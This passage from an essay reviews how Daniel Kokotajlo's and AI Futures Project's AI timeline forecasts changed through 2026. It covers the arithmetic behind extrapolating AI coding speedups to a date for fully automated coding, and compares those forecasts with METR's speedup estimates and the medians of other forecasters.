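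That correction may have gone too far. The November estimate is about a working week, which is close to the top of her original range and well below 100 hours. But METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is rough.

### Kokotajlo's later forecasts

Kokotajlo's forecasts moved in both directions. After the debate he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. In another breakdown, which a reader quoted in the comments, he had given a 45% chance that AGI would arrive by the end of 2026. He had also bet about $1,000 in total on his views, although he considered the bets irrational because if he won, AGI would have arrived and money would be worth much less to him.

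At the beginning of 2026 he thought progress was "somewhat slower" than in *AI 2027*. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that he and his co-authors then expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, instead of 2027. By April he had moved his own median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The update defines fully automated coding as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

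AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the forecasts slightly further that summer and estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. Its simplest method extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers at AI companies worked twice as fast with AI as without it, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that fully automated coding would correspond to working 20 times as fast. The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in the spring of 2028.

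The result depends heavily on the starting speedup. A METR study found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated a factor of four, which is probably too high. With the same doubling time, starting at 1.2 gives about 33 months and starting at four gives about 13. The forecast also assumes that only technical difficulty slows progress.

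Even Kokotajlo's colleagues have found Hofstadter's law somewhat useful. An earlier version of their model predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone, in December 2028. Lifland had chosen 2030 to allow for unforeseen problems, and he now thinks that date looks more accurate.

Kokotajlo's median date for automating 99% of remote jobs can't be judged until late 2027, but it looks too early given his own later estimate. In April he estimated that coding alone would be automated in mid-2028, and remote work also includes many jobs whose results are much harder to check. Cotra's and Erdil's 2023 medians are too far in the future to judge, although both have since moved theirs earlier.
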